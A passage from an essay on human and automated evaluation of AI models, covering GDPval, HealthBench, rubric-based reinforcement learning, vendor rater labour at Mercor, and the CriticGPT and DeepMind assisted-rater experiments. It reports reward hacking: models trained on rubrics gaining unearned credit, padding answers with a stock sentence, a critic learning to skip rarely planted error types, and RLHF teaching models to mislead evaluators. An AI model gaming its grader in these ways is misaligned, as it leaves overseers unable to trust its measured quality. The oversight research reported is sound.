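A grader who called every comparison a tie would score at least 50% on this measure, so the experts were less than halfway from that to perfect agreement. Patwardhan and colleagues thought kappa and Krippendorff's alpha were less suitable because the graders' verdicts form an ordered scale, but alpha can account for such a scale. The automated grader also agreed less with experts about the work of capable OpenAI models, which the researchers link to evidence that models favour their own answers. This makes the automated grader a poor choice for comparing OpenAI's models with a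 competitor's.

A second round of judging illustrates the 71% figure. OpenAI took tasks on which an expert had preferred the human's work to GPT-5's and asked other experts how bad the model's work was. They judged the model's work better than the human's in about 23% of their verdicts, and catastrophic if put to real use in roughly 3%.

### When a small gap means little

If every comparison had a right answer and the experts made independent mistakes, 71% agreement would mean each expert was correct about 82% of the time. Mistakes at that rate would shrink a true gap of 10 percentage points between two models' win rates to a measured gap of about 6.5.

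Each model had nine comparisons on each gold task. A win rate near 50% would have a margin of error of about 2 points either way if all the comparisons were independent, and about 7 points if the nine verdicts on each task always matched. The actual margin is somewhere in between. In 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, equalled or beat the human expert in 47.6% of comparisons, which is hard to distinguish from 50%. In a 2026 poster on *GDPval*, the leading model's figure is roughly 74%, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

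Even a precisely measured gap between two models may have more than one explanation. Experts favoured Claude for its layout and GPT-5 for its accuracy, so their ranking depends on how much the experts cared about appearance, and hiring more experts would not settle whether they cared about it too much. Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs its own version of the test, placed GPT-6 Astra about 45 Elo points below GPT-5.6 Sol, which implies that graders would prefer Sol's work about 56% of the time. Astra took 24 steps per task and Sol took 45, so Astra's work may have been less thorough, or it may have contained less of something that graders happen to like.

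The problem grows as models improve. In GDPval, agreement was highest for the weakest models, whose work was easy to tell from a professional's. HealthBench's physicians likewise agreed about clearly good or bad answers and disagreed about borderline ones, though part of that pattern follows from how Borgohain and Mariathas measured quality. Experts are therefore least likely to agree on the differences that matter most to a lab choosing between two strong models.

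### Rubrics as rewards

Developers can use a rubric to train a model as well as test it. This is useful where, unlike in mathematics, no program can check the answer. A grading model marks the answer on each criterion, and the weighted marks replace the reward model's score. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) used human-written rubrics, which averaged 10.4 criteria for everyday requests and 18 for science and mathematics problems written by experts.

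*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, all at Scale AI, 2026) studies what goes wrong when models are trained with rubrics. Its reward gives points for avoiding faults as well as for merits, then divides by the total of all the weights. The answer in the table above would earn 7/16, or 0.44, and an answer that met no criteria would earn 4/16. For any one question, this reward ranks answers in the same order as HealthBench's formula does.

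The researchers trained a small model on medical and scientific questions, once with a weak grader and once with a strong one. A panel of three leading models then judged the same answers by the same rubrics. As training with the weak grader went on, a larger share of the model's gains were false. In medicine, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of the criteria that the weak grader newly counted as met at the start of training, and 65% at the end. With the strong grader, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%.

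Both graders mistakenly gave full credit when an answer met only half of a two-part criterion, implied something without stating it, or was merely on the right topic. Rubric writers can prevent some of these mistakes by splitting two-part criteria, as PRBench's rules require.

A stronger grader did not make up for gaps in the rubrics. When the panel used the rubrics, it preferred the medical answers of the model trained with the strong grader to the original model's on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubrics, it preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete, but longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, which are much easier to list than all the ways an answer can mislead.

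Those rubrics came from an automated collection, but HealthBench's expert-written criteria have the same imbalance, with 76% of their weight on things to include. The trained model's HealthBench score was still rising at the end of training, even though judges without a rubric thought its answers had become worse.

All the judges in the experiment were models, including those that worked without rubrics, and the researchers ran each kind of training only once. They also did not test whether rewriting the rubrics would solve the problem. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives an example of what a rewrite would have to prevent. A model can satisfy a criterion that rewards advice to consult a doctor by pasting the same sentence onto every answer.

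Researchers have begun to test remedies. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) hides a random part of each rubric at every training step, so that the model can't rely on the same criteria each time. Hiding 30–50% of the criteria worked best. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) deliberately gave graders known biases to find out which ones a model discovers and when. Neither approach supplies criteria that the expert forgot to write.

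### Credentials and judgment

Even a careful layperson couldn't write the criterion about urgent care for a feverish baby without knowing the fact behind it. Credentials are a sensible filter for this kind of knowledge. It is harder to know whether people who know the facts will also judge an answer well.

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt it. Three certified psychiatrists used a shared rubric with eight factors to rate 360 answers to invented messages from people in distress. The researchers measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which is near 1 when differences between ratings come from the answers and near 0 when they come from the raters. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, below the common minimum of 0.40. The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm.

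Interviews suggested that the three psychiatrists disagreed because of different priorities rather than carelessness. One put immediate safety first, another wanted to keep the person talking, and the third gave more weight to culture. An average of their ratings might describe an answer that none of them would give. Three people are too few to show how psychiatrists in general would divide, but their disagreement shows that training and a shared rubric don't guarantee agreement. Jafari and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis in which clinicians predicted suicide only slightly better than chance, so even unanimous experts could have been wrong.

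The psychiatrists each had their own consistent standard, whereas HealthBench's physicians hardly differed in strictness. This may be partly because the physicians answered yes or no to concrete criteria, while the psychiatrists rated broader qualities on five-point scales. But narrow questions don't always help. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), people who graded students' work agreed better on overall quality than on single criteria. On economics tasks, only 5 of 31 criteria reached tentatively acceptable agreement. DeepMind's raters, however, agreed more when they judged specific rules, so a team has to test its own questions.

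A behavioral scientist would know how to run such tests. One of the simplest is to show an expert the same case twice, some weeks apart. Nobody did this for HealthBench, so we don't know how much of the disagreement comes from individual physicians being inconsistent. It could be a lot, since pathologists in a study that Borgohain and Mariathas cite repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time when they looked again at biopsies with borderline abnormalities.

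Agreement among experts also depends on what they are asked to do. Independent experts endorsed 93.9% of the criteria that other experts had written for PRBench. When pairs of experts applied the criteria to answers, their kappa was 0.59, and GPT-4.1's kappa with the experts was 0.61. Experts can easily approve a reasonable criterion that someone else has written. A stricter test would have two lawyers separately write rubrics for the same question, then check how many criteria the rubrics shared and whether they ranked the answers alike.

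Psychologists who design tests have long had methods for checking whether the items cover what the test is meant to measure. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) applies several of these methods to rubrics, including a check for criteria that don't relate to any objective. But its panel consists of "expert personas" simulated by a model, and they may share that model's blind spots.

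Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested whether rewriting the parts of rubrics on which model judges disagreed would bring the judges closer to each other and to human experts. They stated their hypotheses in advance and, as a control, made the same kinds of edit to randomly chosen parts. On a set of summaries, the rewriting raised agreement among the judges (alpha) by 0.07 but did not bring them measurably closer to human experts. On HealthBench, it did neither by the standards they had set.

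None of these skills replaces a doctor's knowledge, and a psychologist could not have told the three psychiatrists which of them was right. But a psychologist can help work out whether experts disagree because the case is vague, because their own judgments are inconsistent, or because they have different views of good care.

### The missing outcome

Part of the HealthBench work meets three of the four marks of research. OpenAI compared physicians working with and without a model's draft to test whether they can still improve a model's answer, which is a general question about oversight. It also published its physicians' verdicts, which made the later study of their disagreement possible. HealthBench lacks the fourth mark, an independent truth, because physicians wrote the criteria and OpenAI tested the grader by whether it agreed with physicians. For some questions, OpenAI could have checked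 the criteria against published treatment guidelines or clinical trial results.

GDPval has a weaker claim to being oversight research. It compares models carefully, but it uses the experts to measure the models, and OpenAI didn't vary the conditions under which they judged. OpenAI did estimate how much time oversight takes. An expert needs 109 minutes on average to review a model's work and 404 minutes to do the task alone. If experts try GPT-5 once and redo the work whenever it falls short, they finish about 1.12 times as fast as they would alone. The estimate leaves out the harm from catastrophic mistakes that the expert misses. It also assumes that the expert can tell when the work falls short. Experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time, so this assumption needed testing, for example by planting known errors in the work and counting how many the reviewers found.

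OpenAI released the prompts and reference files for the 220 gold tasks and opened its automated grader to the public, so outsiders can test new models. Outsiders would need the experts' individual verdicts and written reasons to study the experts themselves.

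## Buying judgment through vendors: Mercor and xAI's in-house alternative

HealthBench took a year to build, but a lab that finds its newest model weak at chemistry wants chemists much sooner, and usually pays a vendor to find them. Mercor is one of the leading vendors, and its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026). Three 19-year-olds founded Mercor in 2023 to match overseas engineers with technology companies. It moved into human data because many AI developers asked it for professionals.

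Josh Dzieza's report for The Verge and New York Magazine (March 2026) describes such work in detail from the raters' side, based on conversations with more than 30 workers at Mercor and other vendors. Mercor's published instructions to customers and raters include details that the workers could not see.

### From a lab's request to a batch of data

A campaign begins with a proposal. Mercor asks the lab how much data it needs, what mix of cases it wants and what it is trying to improve. Mercor charges a flat percentage of the raters' pay, according to its customer guide.

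Mercor keeps its *Generalist Expert* advertisement open even when it has no work to offer, so that some raters are already waiting when a project starts at short notice. Applicants talk on camera to an AI interviewer. Katya, a former freelance journalist who asked Dzieza not to use her real name, spoke to a male voice called Melvin that asked specific questions about her résumé. Mercor considers the interview alongside work experience, education and sometimes citations to a candidate's papers, then shows the lab the profiles of those it has chosen.

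The Turkish news site bianet reports that vendors' AI interviewers also use candidates' pacing and enunciation to measure how logically they think. If so, vendors are selecting for fluent speech, much as Anthropic once selected for good writing. But a chemist who speaks fluently may not be quick to spot a fault in someone else's answer.

Everyone Mercor places is an independent contractor, with no route to a permanent job. Most work by the hour and track their time in Insightful, a monitoring program that takes a few screenshots an hour while its timer runs. Mercor's *Contracts* promises hourly pay whatever the quality of the work, though raters who do poor work may lose future offers. Mercor removes hours if the screenshots show no activity, or if the rater used AI on a task where the rules forbid it. A second kind of contract, typical of rubric projects, pays a fixed sum for a set of items.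 The rater earns nothing until Mercor has approved all of them, and the contract may end without notice if the customer changes its plans.

New raters receive a project document with instructions and contacts, and join a Slack channel. On Katya's first project, hundreds of people were writing requests for a chatbot, the ideal answer to each, and a rubric defining that answer. Each task took several hours, and other workers then reviewed the results. Some people grade rubrics, others use them to grade answers, and others write out the steps that lead to an ideal answer, in the form of the chatbot's own reasoning.

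Labs sometimes want only tasks that their current model fails, which workers call "stumpers". For these, Mercor may first have a team invent a company. The team members play consultants or bankers and write a hundred or more emails, slides and forecasts. A second team uses these documents to devise requests that the model fails, then writes the rubrics. One worker's project contained a reference to a "Management Consulting World No. 133", so there may have been many such teams.

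To check quality, Mercor recommends including gold items (tasks with known answers), closely reviewing each new rater's first few tasks, and having several raters judge the same answer. It tracks each rater's quality, volume and cost, and removes those who fall short. After a batch is finished, it goes to the lab, and the project pauses while the lab tests whether the data improves its model. During the pause, raters stay on the project with a weekly limit of zero hours.

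After the pause, the lab may want something slightly different, and the vendor's cost estimate may no longer hold. Suppose a vendor has promised 1,000 chemistry tasks at four hours each and pays chemists $60 an hour, for a total of $240,000. If the lab's new instructions raise the time to six hours per task, the total becomes $360,000. If the lab won't pay more, the vendor can cut the hourly rate to $40 or tell the chemists to finish in four hours anyway. People across the industry described this pattern to Dzieza. Mercor charges an hourly fee and earns more when a task takes longer, so it should have little reason to hurry anyone, but it still has to keep a customer who expected a lower bill.

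### What each party can see

| Party | Usually sees | May not see |
|---|---|---|
| Lab | Profiles of chosen raters, figures on their quality and cost, the finished data | Work done with the timer off, confusion that raters never report |
| Vendor | Interviews, recorded hours, screenshots, messages, the data | Why the lab wants the data, what it will want next |
| Rater | Instructions, their own tasks, messages from supervisors | The lab's name, the purpose of the data, most other stages |

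Katya's supervisors referred to the customer only as "the client". Workers who find out which lab it is are not allowed to tell even their colleagues. A senior employee of one large vendor told Dzieza that labs want to withhold information from vendors, so vendors do the same to their workers.

Some secrecy improves judgments, because a rater who doesn't know who made a model can't favour its maker. OpenAI hid the source of each piece of work from GDPval's experts for this reason. But a rater may need to know the purpose of an answer to judge it. In her second project, Katya rated chatbot conversations, many apparently with people in Malaysia and Vietnam who were practising English. One criterion was whether the chatbot's tone was appropriate, but she could only guess whether the client was building a language tutor, which should perhaps correct every mistake, or a general assistant, which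 would be tiresome if it did.

### What workers reported

Nearly every Mercor worker Dzieza interviewed described rising demands, shorter time limits and falling pay as projects continued. Katya's first project paused two days after she started, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it was over. A later project was almost the same, but she also had to stump the model, with no extra time and for $8 an hour less. For a retail expert who wrote problems meant to stump the model, the target time per task fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half.

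In November 2025, Mercor ended a project for Meta in which about 5,000 people tagged Instagram videos for $21 an hour. It then invited them to do the same job for $16. The new project had fewer Slack channels, no direct messages between workers and no team leaders to answer questions.

Workers for other vendors have similar complaints. A communications specialist whom bianet calls Victoria said that her client cut the time allowed for each task, and that she wasn't paid for tasks that ran over. The number of workers tripled, and her paid work fell from 20 hours a week to three hours over her last two weeks. She didn't name her vendor, and what she described doesn't match Mercor's published terms for hourly work. The screenwriter Ruth Fowler, writing under her own name, reported that she was hired for and dismissed from seven projects on four platforms between February and April 2026 (excerpted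 in Longreads, 2026).

Mercor told Dzieza that contract work can "extend, pause, or end at any time" as a client's needs change, and that many complaints came from people who expected a full-time job. It told Fowler that it tries to give workers as much notice as possible.

Most of these workers are anonymous because they fear losing work, so outsiders can't check their individual stories. People with a grievance may also be more willing to talk to a reporter. Thirty interviews can't show how common an experience is among the 30,000 professionals who Mercor says work on its platform each week. Some workers do well, including a playwright who was earning $10,000 a month, and Katya enjoyed her first project.

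Still, Mercor's own documents confirm much of the background, including the monitoring, the pauses and the contracts that may lapse without notice. Dzieza also quotes a message about the $16 project in which a supervisor told existing workers in states with a higher minimum wage that they could carry on at that rate.

### How these conditions could change the data

Low pay may not lead to bad data. In *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"* (2009), Mason and Watts found that paying Mechanical Turk workers more led them to do more work, but not better work. If the same holds for professionals, a pay cut may slow a project or drive people away without making the remaining answers worse. But the study covered small online tasks, and a lawyer who can earn more elsewhere may react differently.

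It can even be sensible for a lab to hurry its raters. Suppose a careful chemist judges an answer correctly 85% of the time, and a hurried one 80% of the time. If three hurried chemists make independent mistakes, their majority verdict is right 90% of the time, which is better than the careful chemist working alone. This stops working if they all skip the same step, as many of Anthropic's early raters seem to have done by not checking links. The workers' accounts make it urgent to find out whether haste produces independent or shared mistakes, but they can't settle the question. A team could test this by giving randomly chosen raters different time limits on gold items.

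Time limits also distort the record of how long the work takes. Chris, a television producer, turned off the timer while he read instructions and kept working unpaid when he went over the target. If a task takes five hours and he records three and a half, the lab may base its next target on the lower figure. The error also affects planning for human oversight of AI, which requires knowing how long a careful check takes.

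Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) measured chatbot use more directly in *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*. They estimated that around 30% of crowd workers used a language model for a summarizing task when nobody had told them not to. Asking workers not to use one and making it harder to do so, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut this by about half. Summaries written with a model's help were good but similar to one another. Summaries from workers who were asked to avoid models contained fewer of the essential details, so a ban can lower the quality of the work.

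Vendors forbid undisclosed AI use and watch for it, so the rate on a Mercor project could be much lower, though it isn't zero. The retail expert turned off Insightful and asked two chatbots to rewrite her request so that they couldn't answer it. Then she had another chatbot make the result sound more human. The client's model may still have failed to answer the request, but the request reflected what chatbots find difficult rather than her experience of retail. A test made of such requests could miss the mistakes that a shop manager would notice.

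Raters who fear dismissal may also give the answer they think a reviewer wants. Chris said that raters who asked for guidance could get a picture of a corgi rolling its eyes with the words "Use your judgment". Victoria's colleagues worried that they could lose their place over one poorly rated task. Raters in that position have good reason to copy whatever passed last time. Nobody appears to have measured how often this happens at vendors, but it would make agreement between raters misleading. Mercor tells customers that high agreement means their instructions and rubric are clear. It could also mean that raters have learned a reviewer's habits, as the BeaverTails raters learned the researchers' definition of harm, or that several of them asked the same chatbot.

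Rater turnover may make a model seem to change when it hasn't. Suppose experienced raters pass 70% of a model's answers and new ones, who read the rubric more strictly, pass 60%. If new raters replace half of the experienced ones between two batches, the pass rate falls to 65% for the same model. A vendor can catch this by having all raters judge a few of the same answers, as OpenAI's summary raters did. But what the departed raters knew about hard cases is lost unless someone wrote it down.

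The scramble for tasks can also affect whose judgment reaches the lab. Katya described people dropping everything to claim new work before it ran out. Whoever is free then and works fastest will supply more of the data. Mercor warns customers about a similar problem with which tasks get done. If a lab closes a batch before it is finished, raters may have done the easy tasks and left the difficult ones the lab most needed.

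### The money, and the breach of 2026

AI companies collectively pay billions of dollars for professionals' criteria, according to Dzieza. A more exact figure is hard to find. *The Invisible Labor of AI*, an Online Journalism Awards entry for Dzieza's reporting, mentions an estimated cost of $10 billion a year, but the estimate could refer to Mercor or to the whole industry. If bianet is right that Mercor's gross revenue was running at about $2 billion a year in June 2026, the estimate can't be for Mercor alone.

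Four months earlier, bianet reports, Mercor's revenue was running at $760 million a year. Divided among 30,000 people working each week, that is roughly $490 per person per week before Mercor takes its share. At $50 an hour, this would pay for less than ten hours' work. The estimate is crude because it combines figures from different sources and hides large differences between workers, but it fits the accounts of people waiting for tasks. Vendors' larger numbers usually include everyone available to work, not just those working. Mercor has advertised a pool of over 300,000 experts, and Scale AI claims more than 700,000 graduates.

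A vendor that serves several labs also holds information about all of them. When a lab asks for organic chemistry problems that its model can't solve, the vendor learns that the lab thinks its model is weak in that subject, which would interest the lab's competitors. Mercor warned in its guide for customers that many vendors had already leaked data, and it presented its own service as safer.

In spring 2026 Mercor had a breach of its own. A hacking group planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a widely used tool for connecting software to AI models, and Mercor said it was one of thousands of companies affected. Another group, Lapsus$, claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of data from Mercor. Nolan reported that samples released by Lapsus$ seemed to include Slack data and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Unconfirmed reports suggested that the breach had also exposed some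 customers' datasets and secret projects.

By late April, Mercor faced at least seven class actions from raters, according to Bindley (2026) in The Wall Street Journal. The plaintiffs allege that the breach exposed job interviews, facial data and screenshots of workers' computers, and that Mercor passed monitoring data to its clients. If the last claim is true, labs can see more of the raters' working day than Mercor's guide for customers suggests. Mercor disputes the claims and said in a statement quoted in PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026) that it complies with all relevant laws. Meta paused its work with Mercor while it investigated. Anthropic declined to comment, and OpenAI did not respond. If the revenue figures are right, Mercor kept growing despite the breach.

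In earlier lawsuits, workers accused Mercor, Surge AI and Scale AI of treating them as independent contractors while controlling them like employees. Scale AI agreed in April 2026 to pay $12.5 million to settle claims that included unpaid waiting time. These disputes may also affect the data, because the more closely a vendor trains and supervises its raters, the easier it is to argue that they are employees. The careful coaching that OpenAI gave its early raters could now carry a legal risk.

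### Raters on xAI's own payroll

xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, hired many of its raters directly and called them AI tutors. Business Insider reported in September 2025 that its data annotation team had about 1,500 people and that the company had laid off at least 500 of them. xAI told the team that it was cutting back on general tutors to concentrate on specialists, and announced that it would make its specialist team ten times larger. Shortly before the layoffs, managers had asked tutors to take tests that would help sort them into new roles.

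A lab that employs its own tutors has more control than a vendor's customer. It can change the guidelines and explain the change to the tutors directly, without renegotiating a contract. The tutors know whose model they are training and can tell the engineers about a fault that no rubric covers. Those who stay also learn how the model tends to behave. Mercor acknowledges some of these advantages, telling labs that a vendor can slow down their experiments and obscure the quality of the raters.

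Employing raters directly costs more and is harder to reverse. The lab has to find, vet, manage and dismiss them, and pay them even when there is little to do. A standing team also suits a steady need for general judgments better than a sudden need for 50 organic chemists. xAI's layoffs show that direct employment doesn't guarantee continuity either. Business Insider reported that the workers lost access to the company's systems the day they were laid off. That left little chance to pass on what they knew.

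xAI could have learned whether its tests identified good judges by comparing people's scores with the accuracy of their later work. There is no public sign that it did. Bringing raters in-house makes such a study easier to run, but someone still has to want the answer.

### Do the behavioral experts work for vendors?

Labs ask their own program managers mainly for operational experience, perhaps because vendors supply the behavioral expertise. Vendors do have useful methods. Mercor gives sound advice on gold items and calibration, and it recommends comparing only two or three answers at a time to reduce the strain on raters. Surge AI qualified and trained the participants in Bowman and colleagues' oversight experiment.

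However, a company can know that gold items are useful without being able to design a study of why people fail them. Lawyers, designers and scientists complained to Dzieza about inexperienced managers who gave contradictory instructions, and he describes Mercor's management as largely people in their twenties with little work experience. Mercor could still employ trained psychologists alongside them, but there is little sign of this in what it publishes.

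Scale AI's publications, such as PRBench and the study of reward hacking, are better evidence of a research staff. But they study rubrics and the models that apply them, and contain little about how working conditions affect the people who write the rubrics. On this evidence, vendors employ a great many subject experts and some AI researchers, but it is unclear whether they also employ the behavioral experts missing from the labs' advertisements.

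An ordinary Mercor campaign has at most one of the four marks of research, an independent check, and it has that only if its gold items rest on established facts. It lacks the other three because it fills one client's order, it compares raters and models rather than the conditions in which people judge, and the contracts keep its results secret.

Thousands of people on the Meta project did the same job at $21 an hour and then at $16. Katya suspected that Mercor was testing how little it could pay without damaging the data. But Mercor removed the team leaders and most of the Slack channels at the same time, and the people who accepted the lower rate may have differed from those who left. Even with all the data, a researcher could not have told whether a fall in quality came from the lower pay, the lack of help or the change in who did the work. To separate these causes, Mercor would have had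 to assign workers to groups at random and change one thing for each group.

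## Experiments on assisted raters: CriticGPT and DeepMind's fact-checking study

Researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind have varied the help that paid raters receive and measured whether they then judge better. The raters are the subjects of these experiments, an approach Irving and Askell proposed in 2019. Both labs needed cases with known right answers, which ordinary rating campaigns rarely have. OpenAI created such cases by paying people to insert bugs into code that ChatGPT had written.

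### Planting bugs for reviewers to find

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that OpenAI trained to criticise code. CriticGPT quotes parts of an answer and comments on what is wrong with them. In one example, a user had asked for a function that opens files only if they are inside a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's path began with those characters. CriticGPT pointed out that folders with similar names, such as "/safedir-old", would also pass the check. It also warned that opening files in read mode could create vulnerabilities, which greatly exaggerated a minor point.

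To test whether such comments help, the researchers needed known bugs. They paid raters from ChatGPT's usual pool to add subtle bugs to code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each one as if they had found it in a code review. They also asked them to check that an existing critic model missed the bug at least once in three attempts. This excluded the easiest bugs and, if anything, put the critic models at a disadvantage.

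Other raters then reviewed the code. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about 50 minutes on a review. They could run the code and look things up. Some started from a blank form, and others from one that already contained CriticGPT's comments, which they could keep, change or delete. Raters who were given CriticGPT's comments often deleted some but less often added new ones.

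Finally, raters compared four reviews of the same code, none of them their own, without knowing who or what had written them. They had a description of the known bug and scored whether each review mentioned it, whether the review missed any serious problems, and whether it included trivial complaints or imaginary bugs.

CriticGPT found many more of the planted bugs than unaided raters did, and the judges preferred its reviews to the raters' more than 80% of the time. McAleese and colleagues thought the main reason was that the raters made fewer comments. Some raters also didn't know particular Python libraries, and some of the bugs were hard to spot.

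A second test used mistakes that ChatGPT had really made and that a rater had already caught.

| Reviewer | Serious problems found | Trivial or imaginary problems | Preferred to a rater alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater alone | Fewest | Fewest | – |
| CriticGPT alone | About as many as the team | Most | 62.8% |
| Rater with CriticGPT | About as many as CriticGPT | In between | 60.4% |

The two percentages are too close to show that adding a person made CriticGPT's reviews better overall. The person did remove some false complaints that could lead a rater to mark down a good answer.

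False complaints are hard to avoid because a longer list of criticisms is more likely to include both the real bug and an imaginary one. OpenAI controlled this by generating many candidate reviews and choosing the one with the highest total:

total = score from the reward model + λ × number of passages criticised

Raising λ produces longer reviews, which catch more bugs but also give more false alarms. At the same rate of false alarms, a rater working with CriticGPT found more real problems than CriticGPT alone did at any setting of λ. The researchers did not know which setting would help raters most.

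### What a planted bug can and cannot show

When a rater calls an ordinary answer flawless, nobody can tell whether the rater missed a flaw or there was none. Someone who plants a bug in the code knows what the rater should find. A known bug also makes reviews easier to judge. Raters agreed more often on whether a review mentioned the known bug than on whether it contained trivial complaints or missed serious problems. On code without a known bug, they often disagreed about which of two reviews was better.

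However, the answer key covers only the planted bug. When a complaint concerns another line, a rater has to decide whether the problem is imaginary or a real mistake that nobody had noticed. The count of false alarms therefore still depends on raters' opinions. Every program in the test also contained an error, so the results are limited evidence of how assisted raters would treat correct code.

People can plant only the errors they think of. The planted bugs were more severe and harder to find than the real mistakes in the second test, but the real mistakes were also a biased sample, because a rater had already caught every one. Neither set includes errors that nobody would think to plant and no rater would notice, and scalable oversight is largely about such errors. A model can also adapt to the test, as one version of CriticGPT did when it learned to leave out types of error that were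 rare among the planted bugs.

McAleese and colleagues also tested CriticGPT on real training data. They took ChatGPT answers that a rater had called flawless, most of which did not involve code, and looked at those in which CriticGPT reported a problem. Raters who read its criticism agreed in 24% of these cases that it had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second rater checked "flawless" answers without any criticism, only 6% received a similarly low rating. The two figures cannot be compared fairly, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had already picked out. The researchers also did not know which answers were really flawed, so a false criticism would have counted as a success if the rater believed it.

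One experiment directly tested whether raters' verdicts were correct. Raters saw two solutions to a hard programming-contest problem, one that passed the contest's tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to choose between them without running the code. Comments from an early critic did not significantly improve their choices. The researchers suspected that the problems were too hard for the critic, because ChatGPT had needed many attempts to solve them.

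The evidence that CriticGPT would improve training data is indirect. Raters who use it write fuller reviews, but OpenAI did not test whether a model trained on assisted ratings turns out better than one trained on unassisted ratings, because that would have been too expensive. McAleese and colleagues also warned that a critic might give all its users the same new bias, which could do more harm than the scattered mistakes it prevents.

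### DeepMind's fact-checkers

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied fact-checking, a task that many raters do every day. Raters recruited through Prolific saw a sentence from an answer by Google's Gemini model and searched the web to decide whether it was accurate. A separate group of high-quality raters had already supplied the correct labels for the 1,918 sentences in the study.

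They also built a model to do the same job. It splits a sentence into separate claims, searches for evidence, selects quotations, explains its reasoning and gives a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted results and took the most common verdict. They used the share of runs that reached this verdict as the model's confidence.

The model was right 87.7% of the time. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote among them 80.6%. On these figures a lab might as well do without the raters. But the model's confidence was 62% or lower on 280 of the sentences, and there the raters' majority was right 71.3% of the time and the model only 60.5%. The researchers used the raters' verdicts for those sentences and the model's for all the others. The gain is the share of sentences that go to people, multiplied by the people's advantage on them:

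(280 / 1,918) × (71.3% − 60.5%) = 1.6 percentage points

This method, which the researchers call hybridization, brought overall accuracy to 89.3%. It depends on the model being less confident when it is more likely to be wrong, and on people making different mistakes from the model's. The researchers chose the 62% cutoff using the same sentences they measured the result on, so the gain would probably be smaller on new sentences, although several nearby cutoffs also worked.

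### When raters follow the model into error

The same model could also assist the raters. A rater over-relies on an assistant when its mistakes lead the rater to judge worse than they would have alone. Overall accuracy can hide this. Suppose the assistant judges 60 of 100 sentences correctly. Without its help, raters are right on 42 of those 60 sentences and 28 of the other 40. When they see its verdicts, they are right on 51 of the 60 but only 19 of the 40. The total is 70 both times, but the assisted raters repeat more of the assistant's mistakes.

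DeepMind's safety researchers had described this danger in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). They suggested that a rater given a persuasive explanation with an answer might always defer to the assistant, which would defeat the purpose of having a rater.

To test different kinds of help, Jain and colleagues divided raters into ten groups of about 72 people each. One group worked unaided, and the others saw different parts of the model's output. The researchers compared the groups on the 280 sentences where the model had low confidence.

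When the model was right, raters who saw its reasoning and verdict were the most accurate, at 84–86%. When it was wrong, they did significantly worse than unaided raters. A verdict with a confidence score but no reasoning also made raters less accurate when the model was wrong, even though the score indicated that the model was unsure. A verdict alone had no statistically clear effect in these cases.

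Raters did best when they saw only the model's search results and the quotations it had selected, without its conclusions. They were right 73.3% of the time, against 69.3% for the unaided group. When the model was right, their accuracy was 79.3%, against 71.3% without help. When it was wrong, their accuracy was 64.0%, against 61.5%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The unaided figures are slightly inconsistent, because 71.3% and 61.5% should average about 67%, not 69.3%. The size of the benefit is uncertain, but the quotations did no visible harm. A rater who sees only the sources can still reach the right verdict when the model has drawn the wrong one from good sources.

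In a simple form of debate, another group saw two versions of the model's output, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not. This caused no over-reliance but didn't help either. Raters may have ignored it, since it gave them twice as much text as any other kind of help. The researchers also had not trained the model to argue both sides. In the experiment by Recchia and colleagues, reading arguments for both answers did improve accuracy when the model was wrong, so this single result isn't a strong reason to give up on debate.

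### Practice and the 91.3% figure

The study's highest accuracy, 91.3%, came from a further round in which raters who had the quotations judged the low-confidence sentences and the model judged the rest. This was two percentage points higher than the combination of the model and unaided raters. Jain and colleagues present this as a rare case in which people and a model do better together than either does alone, on a realistic task where the model is better than the people.

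The researchers acknowledge that practice, as well as the quotations, could have contributed to the improvement. The unaided verdicts came from the first round, when the task was new to the raters. Anyone who had taken part earlier could join the later round, so many of the assisted raters may have done the task before.

A final round makes this more likely. By then, unaided raters from the same pool were right 82.7% of the time on the full set of sentences, up from 75.1%. Combining their majority votes with the model's verdicts gave 90.3% accuracy. Quotations no longer made a significant difference. Showing the model's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made the practised raters significantly worse on the difficult sentences.

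The improvement may be partly due to weaker raters dropping out between rounds. But if practice explains most of it, a lab could gain more by keeping its raters than by building them an assistant. The vendor projects that Mercor's workers describe, which end suddenly and have high turnover, would lose this benefit. A lab would also need to retest an assistant as its raters gain experience, because help that suits a beginner can hinder the same person a few weeks later.

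### Answers that look right

A model assisting a rater can mislead them, but the answer they are judging may also be misleading. RLHF could make this worse by rewarding answers that merely look right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this with human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024).

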